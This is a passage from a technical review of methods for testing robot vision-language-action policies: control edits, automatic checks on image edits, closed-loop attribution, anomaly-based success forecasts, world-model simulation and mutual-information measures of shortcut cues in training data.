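Regenerating the same white counter moves the action almost as much as replacing it with wood, so these data give no good reason to think that the colour or material matters. Without this control edit, the policy would seem to depend on the counter, because the swap moves the action three times as much as resampling does (first and third rows). The positive control shows that the policy does respond to the image in these frames. If the swap had moved the action by 18 mm, the case for reliance on the counter would be much stronger.

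Subtracting 4.1 mm from 4.6 mm does not give the background's contribution, because both numbers are lengths of movements that also have directions. Suppose that in one frame the control edit moves the predicted position 3 mm to the right and the background swap moves it 4 mm forward. Subtracting the lengths gives 1 mm. But if editing artefacts moved the prediction 3 mm to the right in both cases, the new background must have moved it 3 mm to the left and 4 mm forward, a distance of 5 mm. For the averages in the table, the background's contribution could be anywhere from 0.5 to 8.7 mm, ignoring sampling noise.

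Even this range assumes that the two edits leave identical artefacts and that their effects add up, and neither assumption is safe. A generator that draws wood leaves different seams and textures from one that redraws a white surface, and a neural network may respond to a seam only when the surface around it is unfamiliar. Manalu and colleagues did subtract a control, a paraphrase with the same meaning, in their experiments on generated text. For a model called ORION, reversing the stated decision gave a result of −0.018 after the subtraction. The size of an effect cannot be negative, and they sensibly concluded only that the reversal was indistinguishable from the paraphrase.

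It is better to report the scores side by side and to repeat both edits with several random seeds and new backgrounds. The direction of the change can be more informative than its size. In Xing and colleagues' experiment with two bags, a policy that relies on the camera viewpoint should move towards one of the bags when the apparent viewpoint changes. If viewpoint edits consistently shift the action towards that bag, while control edits shift it in no consistent direction, editing artefacts are an unlikely explanation.

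### Checking that the edit changed only what was asked

These comparisons assume that the edit did what the tester requested. *EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic check for this. The check was developed for vision-language models but applies to any pair of original and edited images.

A language model reads the edit instruction and identifies the type of edit and the object concerned. A detector and a segmentation model then outline that object, in the edited image if the edit added it and in the original otherwise. The program enlarges the mask slightly and aligns the edited image with the original to correct for small distortions. It counts a pixel as changed if its colour and local contrast, or the structure around it, differ by more than a set amount. This gives two fractions:

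- r_in, the share of pixels inside the mask that changed
- r_out, the share of pixels outside the mask that changed

An edit passes if r_in is above 10% and r_out is below 30%. Ding and colleagues retried each failed edit once, which fixed about 20% of the failures, and excluded the rest. On 128 edits, the check agreed with one human annotator 89.8% of the time and with another 95.3% of the time. The two annotators agreed with each other 86.7% of the time.

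These settings are too loose for robot images. In a 640 × 480 image with a mask covering a tenth of it, nearly 83,000 pixels outside the mask could change and the edit would still pass, while a can might occupy only 2,000. Also, if the editor shifts the whole picture by a few pixels, the alignment step corrects the shift before the program checks for changes, but the policy still receives an image with the can in a slightly different place. A robot version would need a separate, much stricter limit for the protected region, measured before alignment.

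A filter can also check whether an edit changed the right part of the image. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* describes one that rejects an image if more than 20% of its pixels changed, or if less than half of the changed area overlaps the object named in the edit. This filter and an initial check that the image contained a removable object together kept only 35.5% of the candidates from one dataset and 41.1% from another. Discarding so many images means generating more candidates, and it also affects the conclusion. The remaining images are easy to edit, perhaps with small, isolated objects on plain surfaces, and a policy may behave differently in the cluttered scenes that the filter discarded.

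Pixel counts are also a poor measure of whether an edit removed everything it should have, including the object's shadow. Manalu and colleagues had five annotators compare three object-removal methods on driving scenes by rating a sample of 100 outputs from 1 to 5. The annotators first rated the realism of the edited frame without seeing the original, then compared the two side by side on three other questions.

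| Question | DiffuEraser | RORem | ObjectClear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the edited frame look real? | 3.19 | 3.40 | 4.45 |
| Is the object gone and the gap well filled? | 3.24 | 3.65 | 4.64 |
| Are its shadows, reflections and glare gone? | 3.21 | 3.44 | 4.67 |
| Is the rest of the scene unchanged? | 3.96 | 4.12 | 4.70 |

ObjectClear received the highest rating on every question, with the largest lead on shadows, reflections and glare. It can edit beyond the object's mask to remove these effects, so a strict limit on changes outside the mask would wrongly penalise it. For object removal, the permitted region should include both the object and its shadow.

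Manalu and colleagues inspected the final images and excluded scenes in which evidence of the object remained, such as one where a vehicle had disappeared but the red glare of its tail lights stayed on the road. They also reviewed and corrected the masks by hand in every camera view that showed the object. This is slow work, but it was manageable for a diagnostic test that ended up with only 104 to 164 objects per model. A control edit is still necessary because inspection misses traces that people cannot see.

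### From one action to a whole task

Even when the edit is perfect and the action clearly changes, the test doesn't show whether the robot would fail. A prediction that is 2 cm off while the gripper is far from the can may not matter, because the policy can correct its path using the next images, but a 3 mm error as the gripper closes may ruin the task. Averaging the error over all frames can hide such a critical mistake, because every frame gets equal weight and only a few among hundreds are critical.

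In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) tested how well the immediate change in action identifies the inputs that a policy needs to complete a task. They used the VLA OpenVLA-OFT on 30 simulated tasks from LIBERO. The policy had four inputs: an outside camera, a wrist camera, the robot's own state and the instruction. They divided a successful run of each task into three to six phases based on changes in the arm's movement. Each block was one input during one phase, such as "wrist camera during the second phase".

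The static method then ranked the blocks by replacing the input in each one and measuring the immediate change in action. Their own method reran the whole task in a closed loop with different sets of blocks replaced, so an early error could affect everything the policy saw afterwards. It restored the blocks one at a time in 128 random orders and scored each block by how much restoring it raised task success on average. This average estimates the Shapley value, a standard way to divide credit among contributors whose effects depend on one another.

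To compare the rankings, Kim and Park replaced the top one to five blocks from each and reran the tasks. Replacing the top blocks of a good ranking should greatly reduce success. On a summary score for this loss, the closed-loop ranking reached 0.810, the static ranking 0.670 and a random ranking 0.278. When they instead kept only the top blocks and replaced everything else, the closed-loop ranking scored 0.104 and the static ranking 0.030. The difference between these two rankings was statistically significant in both tests. Ranking blocks by the immediate change in action, as the static ranking does, is therefore much better than ranking them at random, but it misses some of the inputs that decide the outcome.

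A policy needs different inputs at different times. In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important input changed at least once from one phase to the next. In the LIBERO-Goal tasks, the instruction mattered most near the beginning, while the wrist camera and robot state became more important later. A tester who edits recorded frames can at least report the resulting change in the policy's actions separately for the approach, the grasp and the placement.

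The arm's path isn't a reliable substitute for task success either. When Kim and Park replaced the earlier input in pairs of blocks that carried overlapping information, a later input often restored task success. In 62.5% of all the overlapping pairs they tested for recovery, this happened without the arm meeting their criterion for a return towards its original path.

Because of this overlap, changing one thing at a time can miss a dependence. If a policy can recognise a training scene from either the tabletop or the wall, replacing only the tabletop may have no effect. In Kim and Park's data, the average contribution of a later block in such pairs rose from 0.025 to 0.082 once they had replaced the earlier one. Sobolewski and colleagues found something similar with pairs of image corruptions, though only in a trained model's predictions. For OpenVLA, the model predicted that removing both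 corruptions would sometimes reduce the risk of failure by much more than the sum of the two separate reductions. A tester who suspects two cues should therefore edit each one alone and then both together.

On the other hand, D'urso and colleagues found that action drift tracked task failure closely. They trained policies for two simulated tasks and tested them under 22 visual conditions, including changes to lighting, background and distractors, with 100 runs per condition. The rank correlation between average drift and failure rate was 0.95 for stacking cubes and 0.88 for passing a cube between two arms. This is compatible with Kim and Park's result because D'urso and colleagues ranked whole visual conditions for one policy and averaged over many frames, whereas Kim and Park asked which input mattered in which part of a task. A high rank correlation also doesn't give a threshold above which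 the robot fails. A simulator rendered the altered scenes, so artefacts from a generative editor couldn't inflate the drift.

A test of this kind does not require generative editing. For camera images, Kim and Park used four replacements: the average image from a group of tasks, a uniform grey, a heavy blur, and random noise. All four produced similar rankings, with rank correlations between 0.73 and 0.82. Such replacements are easy to make and exactly reproducible, and they avoid the risk that a generator also moves the can. But a grey image is unlike anything in the training data, and they acknowledge that this may affect the size of the scores, which is why they emphasise the rankings. Because they replaced each camera's entire image, they could show that the policy needed the wrist camera, but not which object in its view mattered. One could grey out only the tabletop, but the policy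 might then fail because of the grey patch rather than the missing wood. A generative edit can put another plausible tabletop there instead, though it may introduce artefacts, whose effect the tester has to measure with control edits.

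## Can edited scenes predict how a real robot will perform?

An edit can change a policy's output without making the robot fail, so forecasts based on edited images need to be checked against real trials, as two Google DeepMind studies did. Majumdar and colleagues edited the first frame of an episode and measured how unfamiliar the result was to the policy, without simulating any movement. Ten months later, *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) started from an edited scene and let the policy act inside a generated video. Both teams then recreated the edited conditions with a real robot and counted how often it succeeded.

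### Predicting success from the first frame

Majumdar and colleagues' method, RoboART, is meant for someone who knows how well a policy works under normal conditions and wants to know how much worse it would do in, say, blue light or with a laptop on the table. They trained two policies to grasp objects with one arm of a two-armed robot. A motion planner automatically produced the more than 3,000 training demonstrations, all with the same lighting and pink mat. Both policies received images from an overhead camera and a wrist camera, plus a point that an operator marked to show which object to pick up.

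One was a standard diffusion policy, which generates a short run of movements the way a diffusion model generates an image. The other was a hybrid that output a single position when the arm was far from any object, leaving a motion planner to work out the path, and switched to detailed movements near the object. Each policy succeeded in about 65% of 30 trials under normal conditions.

For each change tested, the researchers edited 100 first frames from held-out episodes, using the image generator and model-based check described earlier. They gave the checking model only a shortened version of each edit instruction, because the full version made it reject many acceptable images.

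The program then passes each edited frame o through the policy and reads out the internal representation, or embedding, φ(o). It compares this embedding with those of normal training frames, finds the k most similar ones, and averages the cosine distance to them:

s(o) = (1/k) Σᵢ [1 − φ(o)·φ(oᵢ) / (‖φ(o)‖ ‖φ(oᵢ)‖)]

The cosine distance between two embeddings is 0 when they point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. For the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the product in the numerator is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the distance is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. The real embeddings had 512 numbers for the hybrid policy and about 264,000 for the diffusion policy.

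A frame counts as an anomaly if its score s(o) is above a threshold τ. RoboART sets τ by conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to choose a cut-off that limits how often new examples of the same kind will exceed it. RoboART scores n unedited held-out frames and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold τ is the score at position (n + 1)R, rounded up, where R is the policy's normal success rate. With 70 held-out frames and a success rate of 65%, the position is 71 × 0.65 = 46.15, rounded up to 47. The 23 frames with higher scores count as anomalies. They make up about 33% of the frames, close to the normal failure rate of 35%.

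For a change f, the anomaly rate and the predicted success rate are

α_f = (edited frames with s(o) > τ) / (all edited frames for f)

predicted success = 1 − α_f

Suppose the normal success rate is 65% and the edit imitates a different table height. If 90 of the 100 edited frames score above τ, then α_f = 0.90 and the predicted success rate is 10%.

The threshold guarantees little about this prediction. It limits false alarms on new frames from normal conditions, but this guarantee doesn't extend to edited frames. It also makes the share of anomalies match the share of failures under normal conditions, but the anomalous frames need not be the ones from which the robot fails. Beyond normal conditions, the formula is a hypothesis that unfamiliarity and failure increase together at about the same rate.

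### How close the predictions came

To test the hypothesis, Majumdar and colleagues made twelve changes to the real set-up:

- red, green or blue lighting
- a red, green or blue table background
- a black trash can, a white trash can, a laptop or a candle as a distractor
- a person close to the table
- a different table height

The RoboART evaluation included at least 20 trials of each policy under each change, and more than 500 trials in total. Some of the results would have been hard to guess. In the main example, changing the table height by a few centimetres cut the success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made little difference. RoboART correctly predicted that the table height would do much more harm than the person. It also correctly predicted that the hybrid policy would cope well with distractors and less well with new colours and lighting,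 and that the diffusion policy would be more vulnerable to blue light.

The researchers summarised the accuracy of the predictions in two ways. Spearman's rank correlation compares the predicted order of the twelve changes, from most to least harmful, with the real order, and equals 1 when the two orders are identical. The average error is the mean difference between predicted and measured success rates. The researchers also ran the same detector on real first frames from the trials to see how well it worked without editing.

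| Images given to the detector | Measure | Hybrid policy | Diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 edited frames per change | Rank correlation | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 100 edited frames per change | Average error | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| About 20 real frames per change | Rank correlation | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| About 20 real frames per change | Average error | 0.20 | 0.21 |

With about 20 trials per condition, the measured success rates are imprecise. If a robot succeeds in 13 of 20 trials (65%), the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 82%. The fall to 10% with the new table height is too large to be explained by chance, but a fall from 65% to 50% could easily be. The middle of the ranking from real-robot trials is therefore uncertain too.

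Majumdar and colleagues describe an average error of 0.19 as roughly in the range of noise for 20 trials. Noise could explain an error that large in a single condition, but not in an average over twelve. At a true success rate of 50%, where chance has the largest effect, a perfect forecast would differ from the rate measured in 20 trials by about 0.09 on average. The hybrid policy's error of 0.10 is close to this figure, but the diffusion policy's is about twice as large. Part of the excess may come from the threshold, which depends on a success rate under normal conditions measured in only 30 trials.

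The accuracy also depends on the number of neighbours k and the number of normal frames in the comparison set. The results above use k = 5 with 3,000 frames for the hybrid policy and k = 10 with 500 frames for the diffusion policy. Across all the combinations the researchers tried, the rank correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.79 for the hybrid policy and from 0.17 to 0.75 for the diffusion policy. The 0.17 came from one extreme setting, and most of the diffusion policy's values lay between 0.5 and 0.7. Someone applying the method to a new policy would have no real trials to show which settings work best, so they should expect a correlation nearer the middle of these ranges.

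For the hybrid policy, edited images gave better predictions than real ones, probably because of other differences between the two tests. An anomaly rate based on 20 frames is much noisier than one based on 100, and the researchers also changed other settings. With the diffusion policy, the normal threshold flagged most of the real frames from the changed scenes, so they loosened it by entering a success rate of 80% instead of 65%. The comparison still suggests that better editing alone would not make the predictions accurate, since errors of about 0.2 remained even with photographs of the actual scenes.

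The edits also had visible faults. When the generator turned the lighting blue, it left the objects' shadows unchanged, though real blue lamps would have changed them. It also gave an added object different geometry in the overhead and wrist views, and a separate controlled test is needed to determine whether such a mismatch affects a policy. Edited images cannot represent changes that the cameras cannot see. If someone filled the cans with sand, the first frame would look the same and RoboART would predict no loss in performance.

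### Choosing where to record new demonstrations

A team can use even rough predictions of success to choose which conditions to record next. Majumdar and colleagues tried this with the hybrid policy. They recorded about an hour of real demonstrations, or roughly 100, for each of the three changes with the lowest predicted success (blue light, the new table height and the blue background). They then continued training the policy on batches of 80% original data and 20% new data.

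Success rose two- to sevenfold in these three conditions. It also rose two- to fivefold under the other lighting and background colours, for which the researchers had recorded no new data, and it improved under normal conditions. These multiples make the gains look large because the starting success rates were low. A sevenfold rise is possible only if the robot initially succeeded in about 14% of trials or fewer.

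The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from choosing the right conditions, because it had no comparison policy trained on the same number of new demonstrations from randomly chosen conditions. Performance also improved under normal conditions, which suggests that the additional data and training helped in general.

In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared training a VLA on targeted scenes with training it on random ones, in simulation. They searched 25 simulator settings, such as object positions, camera pose, light position and table colour, for scenes in which the VLA often failed but sometimes succeeded. The search favoured scenes that produced different internal representations in the policy, to avoid repeatedly finding the same weakness. They then trained the VLA on its own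 successes from these scenes. It did better on difficult unfamiliar scenes than the same VLA trained on successes from randomly sampled scenes, which supports targeting.

Zhao and colleagues' method also returns to the worst scenes found so far and varies them further. Majumdar and colleagues fixed RoboART's list of twelve changes at the start and name a search over several rounds as future work. However, Zhao and colleagues' method needs a simulator for the task, which RoboART was designed to avoid building.

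### Running the policy inside a generated video

A first frame doesn't show what happens once the gripper touches something, so Choromanski and colleagues used a world model, a network that predicts the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's planned movements. They made it by further training Veo 2, Google's text-to-video model, on robot recordings. The policy receives a set of images and outputs about a second of movement, the world model generates what the cameras would show, and the policy continues from those images. The test is closed-loop but involves no physical objects.

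The policies were versions of a VLA called Gemini Robotics On-Device, which controls a two-armed robot with four cameras. Testing a changed scene took four steps:

1. An image editor changes the first overhead image according to a written description, for example by adding a pink brush. If the task changes, so does the instruction, from "put banana in bowl with handover" to "put pink brush in bowl with handover".
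2. A separately trained version of Veo 2 generates the side view and the two wrist views from the edited overhead view.
3. The policy acts in the generated video for 8 seconds.
4. A person watches the video and marks it as a success or a failure.

RoboART edits each camera view separately. Editing only the overhead view and deriving the other three from it should make the views agree better, but the generator then has to invent whatever the overhead camera cannot see, such as the side of an object facing the gripper.

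The researchers tested four changes to the scene: adding a red, green or blue cloth, a small soft toy (about 3 to 4 inches), a large soft toy (10 to 12 inches), or an unfamiliar object that the robot had to handle. They then recreated the edited scenes with real objects as closely as they could and ran five versions of the policy in them. The whole study, including tests of eight versions in unedited scenes, took more than 1,600 real trials.

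They looked most closely at Policy A, the version that performed best under normal conditions. The simulator predicted that soft toys would reduce its performance the least, the cloth more, and an unfamiliar object the most. The real trials largely confirmed this, with a Pearson correlation of 0.86 and a mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) of 0.06.

MMRV measures how badly a set of predictions gets the order wrong. It comes from work on the SIMPLER simulator. Let Rᵢ be the real success rate in condition i. For each pair of conditions, the violation V(i, j) is |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the predictions put the two in the wrong order and 0 if they put them in the right order. Then

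MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ V(i, j)

The formula takes the worst ordering mistake involving each condition and averages these over all n conditions. The penalty for swapping two conditions grows with the difference in their success. The same formula can rank policies instead of conditions. The following example uses invented numbers.

| Condition (invented data) | Real success | Predicted success | Worst violation |
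|---|---|---|---|
| Small toy | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Large toy | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Coloured cloth | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar object | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |

The predictions put the two toys in the wrong order. Their real success rates differ by 0.10, so MMRV is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.05. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the two columns follow a straight line, is 0.95. Both values look excellent even though the predictions are 19 percentage points too low on average. Lowering every prediction by the same amount changes neither measure.

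In the study by Choromanski and colleagues, the simulator predicted lower success rates than those measured, in both edited and normal scenes. They could tell which change would hurt Policy A more, but not whether the policy would still succeed often enough to be usable. They report that the video model has difficulty with contact, especially with small objects, and show a case in which a new object appears while the gripper is handling another. *Robotic Video World Models*, a survey by Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026), describes objects that appear, vanish or deform as a general fault of such models. Such an error would lower the predicted success rate if it made a good grasp fail in the video.

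The correlation of 0.86 is also weaker evidence than it seems because it is based on only four types of change. Four pairs of unrelated, normally distributed values would show a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, 14% of the time.

Comparing the five versions of the policy with one another provided more evidence. For the cloth and the soft toys, the versions' predicted and real success rates correlated strongly. With unfamiliar objects, every version did badly and the simulator could not distinguish them well. MMRV is of little use in such a case because no violation can be larger than the real difference between two policies. If all the policies nearly always fail, even a random ranking gets a score close to zero.

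Choromanski and colleagues also used edited scenes to look for dangerous behaviour. In one generated video, Policy A was told to grab a red block quickly and touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. When the team staged these scenes with props, the real robot behaved the same way. These examples show well how edited scenes can find dangers that would be risky to search for physically, but a few confirmed cases are not enough to estimate how many of the simulator's warnings would be false alarms or how many dangers it would miss.

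### What other evaluators found in 2026

Both studies come from the company that built the policies and the image and video generators, and they share authors, including Majumdar. As of October 2026, no independent team seems to have replicated either edited-scene test. Several teams have compared other world models with real trials, but most of this work starts from unedited scenes, so it can show how far to trust a generated video but not how well the editing step works.

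*SC3-Eval* (Tseng, Hussein and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful comparison of real and generated trials. The researchers tested seven versions of π0.5 on clearing a table by sorting utensils and trash. Trained annotators scored real and generated videos without being told which were which, although artefacts may sometimes have revealed the generated ones. The world model produced one set of videos by replaying the movements recorded in the real trials. In the other set, the policy chose its own movements in response to the generated images. The researchers repeated everything with a reversed task, which swapped the destinations of utensils and trash and was not in the world model's training data.

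| Task | Real movements replayed | Policy acts on generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Table clearing | Pearson 0.959, MMRV 0.018 | Pearson 0.984, MMRV 0.022 |
| Reversed task | Pearson 0.962, MMRV 0.022 | Pearson 0.870, MMRV 0.171 |

The predictions became clearly worse only when the task was unfamiliar and the policy was in control. An edited scene usually combines both conditions. These figures are also somewhat inflated, because Tseng and colleagues pooled three success criteria for each policy: following the instruction, lifting the object and placing it. Placing is presumably harder than lifting in both the real world and the video. That alone would raise the correlation, even if the world model's predictions did not distinguish good policies from bad ones.

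*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a still higher Pearson correlation, 0.983, and an MMRV of 0.002 for six generalist policies over 540 evaluations. However, its world model received the first image and the sequence of movements from each matched real session, so the policies did not react to generated images. Movements recorded in a real trial already contain much information about how it went. The test therefore shows that the video follows the robot's movements faithfully, but not that it can predict what a policy would do in a new scene.

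Absolute success rates predicted by these models can be too low or too high. Veo's were too low, but *BridgeV2W* (2026) describes a world model that tends to overestimate success. The paper attributes this to the model learning mostly from successful expert demonstrations, which leads it to "recover" from small errors that would make a real robot fail. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both models tested made tasks easier than they were in reality, though this comparison used only five real trials per task and policy. Because the bias differs between models, there is no standard correction, and a team has to run some real trials to measure the bias of its own simulator.

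Predictions become less accurate on longer tasks because each generated image builds on earlier ones, so errors accumulate. *RoboFQE* (Deng, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested three world models on the simulated LIBERO tasks. On the longest group, with up to 520 steps, the models' estimates of a policy's expected return (a measure of success that favours finishing quickly) were all off by more than 50%. Choromanski and colleagues limited their videos to 8 seconds and regard generating consistent videos of a minute or more as an unsolved problem, so their results do not extend to long household tasks.

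Deng and colleagues propose an alternative that generates no video. They train a network on a fixed set of recordings to estimate how likely a given movement in a given situation is to end in success if the policy takes over afterward. On the longest LIBERO tasks, its error was 5.6%. On a real arm that stacked blocks, its error was 7.5%, while the world models' errors ranged from 10% to 25%, all with wide margins of error. But the method depends on recordings that cover the situations the policy will meet, and they did not establish whether it can rank policies on tasks missing from the recordings. It therefore can't replace scene editing for testing a policy on a tabletop nobody has filmed.

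Scoring can introduce errors too. Choromanski and colleagues relied on people to score the videos and plan to replace them with a vision-language model. *RoboWorld* (2026) gives several examples in which such a model, GPT-4o, gave a high score to a video where the scene had hardly changed and described the task as completed when it was not.

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven world models could predict drops in a policy's success rate between pairs of similar scenes, where the drop was caused by a small change in an object's position, orientation or size. A conventional simulator provided the correct answers. On the benchmark's two-armed tasks, 95.2% of the world models' responses understated the drop. In one example, moving a basket made the policy fail, but the world model still predicted success.

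If generated videos understate the effects of edits in the same way, a predicted fall in success is more trustworthy than a prediction of no change. For example, if a tester changes the tabletop and sees no loss in the video, the policy may still not be robust to that change. Zhang and colleagues varied only the objects' geometry, so it is unclear whether videos also understate the effects of changing colours and backgrounds. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), which draws on 324,000 hand-labelled rollouts, likewise concludes that evaluators should be judged on long runs and unfamiliar scenes as well as on the quality of short videos.

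### From a predicted failure to the cue behind it

If a blue table background halves a policy's success, as forecast, the policy may have learned a shortcut based on the pink mat, or the blue image may be out-of-distribution. RoboART cannot distinguish these explanations because its score measures how unusual the embedding is, not which movement the policy would make. Real trials with a blue background cannot distinguish them either if they record only a success rate.

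The largest effect in Majumdar and colleagues' study came from table height, which is a task-relevant factor rather than a shortcut in the sense used here. When the table is higher, the gripper has to stop higher, so the correct action changes. A policy that fails at a new height has failed to adapt to it. According to the published instructions for the edit that imitated the new height, the generator recoloured the mat, and the program then enlarged the part of the image that contained the table. An alarm could therefore have been a response to the colour, the apparent height or both.

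The study contains some evidence that the detector was not just reacting to editing. The images with an added person or distractor had passed through the same generator, and the method still correctly rated the hybrid policy as fairly robust to them. If traces of editing were enough to trigger the detector, these images should have triggered it too. This evidence is weaker than a proper control edit would provide, because recolouring a whole mat may leave different traces from adding a candle.

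The Veo simulator has a similar gap. In the normal scenes, each video began with real images from all four cameras. In the edited scenes, it began with one edited image and three generated ones. If the policy does worse in an edited scene, some of the drop may come from the generated views. A tester could measure this by taking an unedited overhead image, generating the other three views from it and running the policy from those four images. The ranking of the four types of change is more reliable because all of them went through the same steps, though the model may still render an unfamiliar object less accurately than a plain cloth.

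Watching how a policy fails helps identify the cue it relies on. Choromanski and colleagues found that in many of Policy A's failures with unfamiliar objects, the policy did not follow the instruction. When told to put the pink brush in the bowl, it approached the banana, the object from the original task. This is similar to how the other robot fetched the bag it associated with the camera angle.

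A generated video can misrepresent such mistakes. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the policy dropped the cloth it was meant to collect during the reference run, but reached for the wrong object in the generated video. The seven world models mispredicted how often the policy would make planning errors, such as choosing the wrong target, and execution errors, such as dropping the right one, by 16 to 34 percentage points on average. Someone who relied on the video alone might retrain the policy to follow instructions when its problem was a weak grip.

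Even if the real robot also reaches for the banana, there are two possible reasons. The policy's training may draw it to the banana, or the policy may not recognise the brush and default to the only object it does recognise. Fang and colleagues dealt with a similar ambiguity in simulation by removing the object of the trained task. The same test could be done here by editing the banana out of the image. If the policy then picks up the brush, it can recognise the brush, and the banana was diverting it.

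## Does training on edited scenes break the link between a cue and an action?

Edits that expose a shortcut can also go into the training data to remove it. In the experiment with two bags, the rule "go by the camera" matched every demonstration, so π0 could fit the training data without using the instruction. Suppose someone copies every left-camera frame and edits the copy to look as if the right camera took it, does the reverse for the right-camera frames, and keeps the instructions and recorded actions. The camera rule now predicts the wrong movement in half of the frames, while the instruction rule still fits all of them. Behavioural cloning minimises the average error, so it should favour the instruction.

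This argument doesn't hold if the generator leaves traces in its images, because a policy could then fit every frame by choosing the bag the camera predicts in real images and the other bag in generated ones. Every generated right-camera image comes from a tissue-bag demonstration, so a policy that can tell generated images from real ones still doesn't need the instruction. A policy that learned this rule would fetch the wrong bag on a robot with real cameras, as before. Experiments therefore need to measure reliance on the shortcut using images the generator has not processed.

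Removing demonstrations can also weaken such a link. In *CUPID* (2025), a robot pulls a book from a shelf with either a horizontal or a vertical motion, and each motion occurs more often with one background colour. The method identified the demonstrations that caused failures, which combined horizontal pulling with a white background, and rebalanced the data by removing demonstrations. The resulting policy succeeded in 84% of trials. But removal only works if some demonstrations break the pairing, and the two-bag data contained none. Edits can supply the missing combinations. In image classification, Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, found that exchanging backgrounds between images was very effective even when no original image broke the link. A classifier only has to output a label, though, so this result doesn't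 show that edited frames can teach a robot the right movement.

### Measuring the link in the training data

Xing and colleagues measure the link between task-relevant factors u and task-irrelevant factors v with normalised mutual information. The entropy H of a factor says how unpredictable it is, in bits. It is 0 if the factor never changes, 1 if it has two equally likely values and 2 if it has four. The mutual information I(u, v) is the amount by which knowing v reduces the entropy of u. The normalised version is

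Ī(u, v) = 2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

It is 0 when the factors are independent and 1 when each determines the other.

Their Proposition 3.1 gives this value for a mixture of two datasets. It assumes that the datasets are equally large, that u and v are independent within each one, and that the datasets have no values of u or v in common. Then

Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4), where C = H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂)

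C is the total variety within the datasets. The background reveals which of the two datasets a frame came from, which is one bit of information. The factors are independent within each dataset, so the background reveals nothing more, and I(u, v) = 1. Mixing two equal datasets that do not overlap gives each factor one bit more than its average entropy within the datasets, so H(u) + H(v) = C/2 + 2. Dividing 2 by this sum gives 4 / (C + 4).

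The table gives an example with two tasks, each with one object position, where only the backgrounds vary. The first two rows follow from the proposition, with C = 0 and C = 4. In the other two rows, the tasks share backgrounds, so the values come directly from the definition.

| Backgrounds in the training frames | I(u, v) | H(v) | Ī(u, v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for each task | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four for each task, none shared | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
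| Half the frames keep their own, half draw from a shared pool of four | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.29 |
| The same four for both tasks | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Giving each task four separate backgrounds halves the normalised value, but only because H(v) grows. The background still identifies the task in every frame. This would remain true with a thousand separate backgrounds per task, although the value would fall to 0.17. More variety may make it harder for a network to memorise which background belongs to which task, but only sharing backgrounds between tasks removes the information. A team that edits its recordings should therefore draw the new backgrounds for all tasks from one pool, rather than put one task in generated kitchens and the other in generated offices.

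The third row is closest to common practice, because teams usually add edited frames to the original ones, which still contain the link. Adding the two original backgrounds to the pool helps, and swapping them in half of each task's frames would bring the value to 0 without any new backgrounds.

Edited backgrounds also have to occur about equally often with every task. Xing and colleagues also derive an upper bound for datasets that overlap, but it can fail when the proportions differ between datasets. Suppose two datasets contain the same two object positions and the same two backgrounds, which vary independently within each dataset. The first position and the first background each appear in 90% of frames in one dataset and 10% in the other. The bound is 0, but the true value for the mixture is 0.32.

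Independence within each dataset is also a strong assumption. Xing and colleagues consider it approximately valid, but they found exceptions when they inspected OXE. In one dataset, people moving around the lab changed the background at the same times as the tasks changed. Sharing a pool between datasets would not help in that case unless the tasks within each dataset also shared it.

### Breaking the pairing in simulation and on a real arm

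Mutual information describes the data, and a policy may or may not exploit the link. Xing and colleagues tested whether a policy does so in the simulator LIBERO, on ten tasks in which the robot has to put a bowl on a red plate. The bowl's starting position differs between tasks. They built two training sets, each with its own range of camera angles and its own bowl positions, then tested the policy with bowl positions from one set and camera angles from the other. People scored the policy's reliance on the shortcut from 0 to 1, using the same scale as for the two bags.

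The experiments covered π0, a smaller VLA called MiniVLA, and an image-only diffusion policy. Widening the range of camera angles within each set reduced the shortcut in all three, as did moving the two ranges closer together. The shortcut score fell before success with the swapped pairings rose from zero, so the success rate alone would have missed the early part of the correction. Varying the bowl positions also helped the two VLAs but not the diffusion policy, which receives no instruction and so has less information to use when the camera angle stops being informative.

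In one run that supports the lesson about sharing, the researchers increased the number of camera viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint. MiniVLA's success rate on new pairings of task and viewpoint dropped to zero. If the ten tasks are equally common, this change raises the normalised mutual information between task and viewpoint from 0.46 to 1, so the added variety strengthened the link.

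A simulator rendered all these views, so they had no editing artefacts. The researchers chose the camera ranges to capture the point where each policy's behaviour changed, and the size of the effect may differ on other data.

For the real arm, they returned to π0 and the two bags and tried two remedies. First, they recorded demonstrations of a third task, placing paper in a basket, with both cameras. The shortcut score fell from 0.6 to 0, and success with the swapped pairing rose from 0.2 to 0.75. The second remedy, which needed no new recordings, used a model called ZeroNVS to convert every image to the other camera's view. The score fell to 0.15 and success rose to 0.55.

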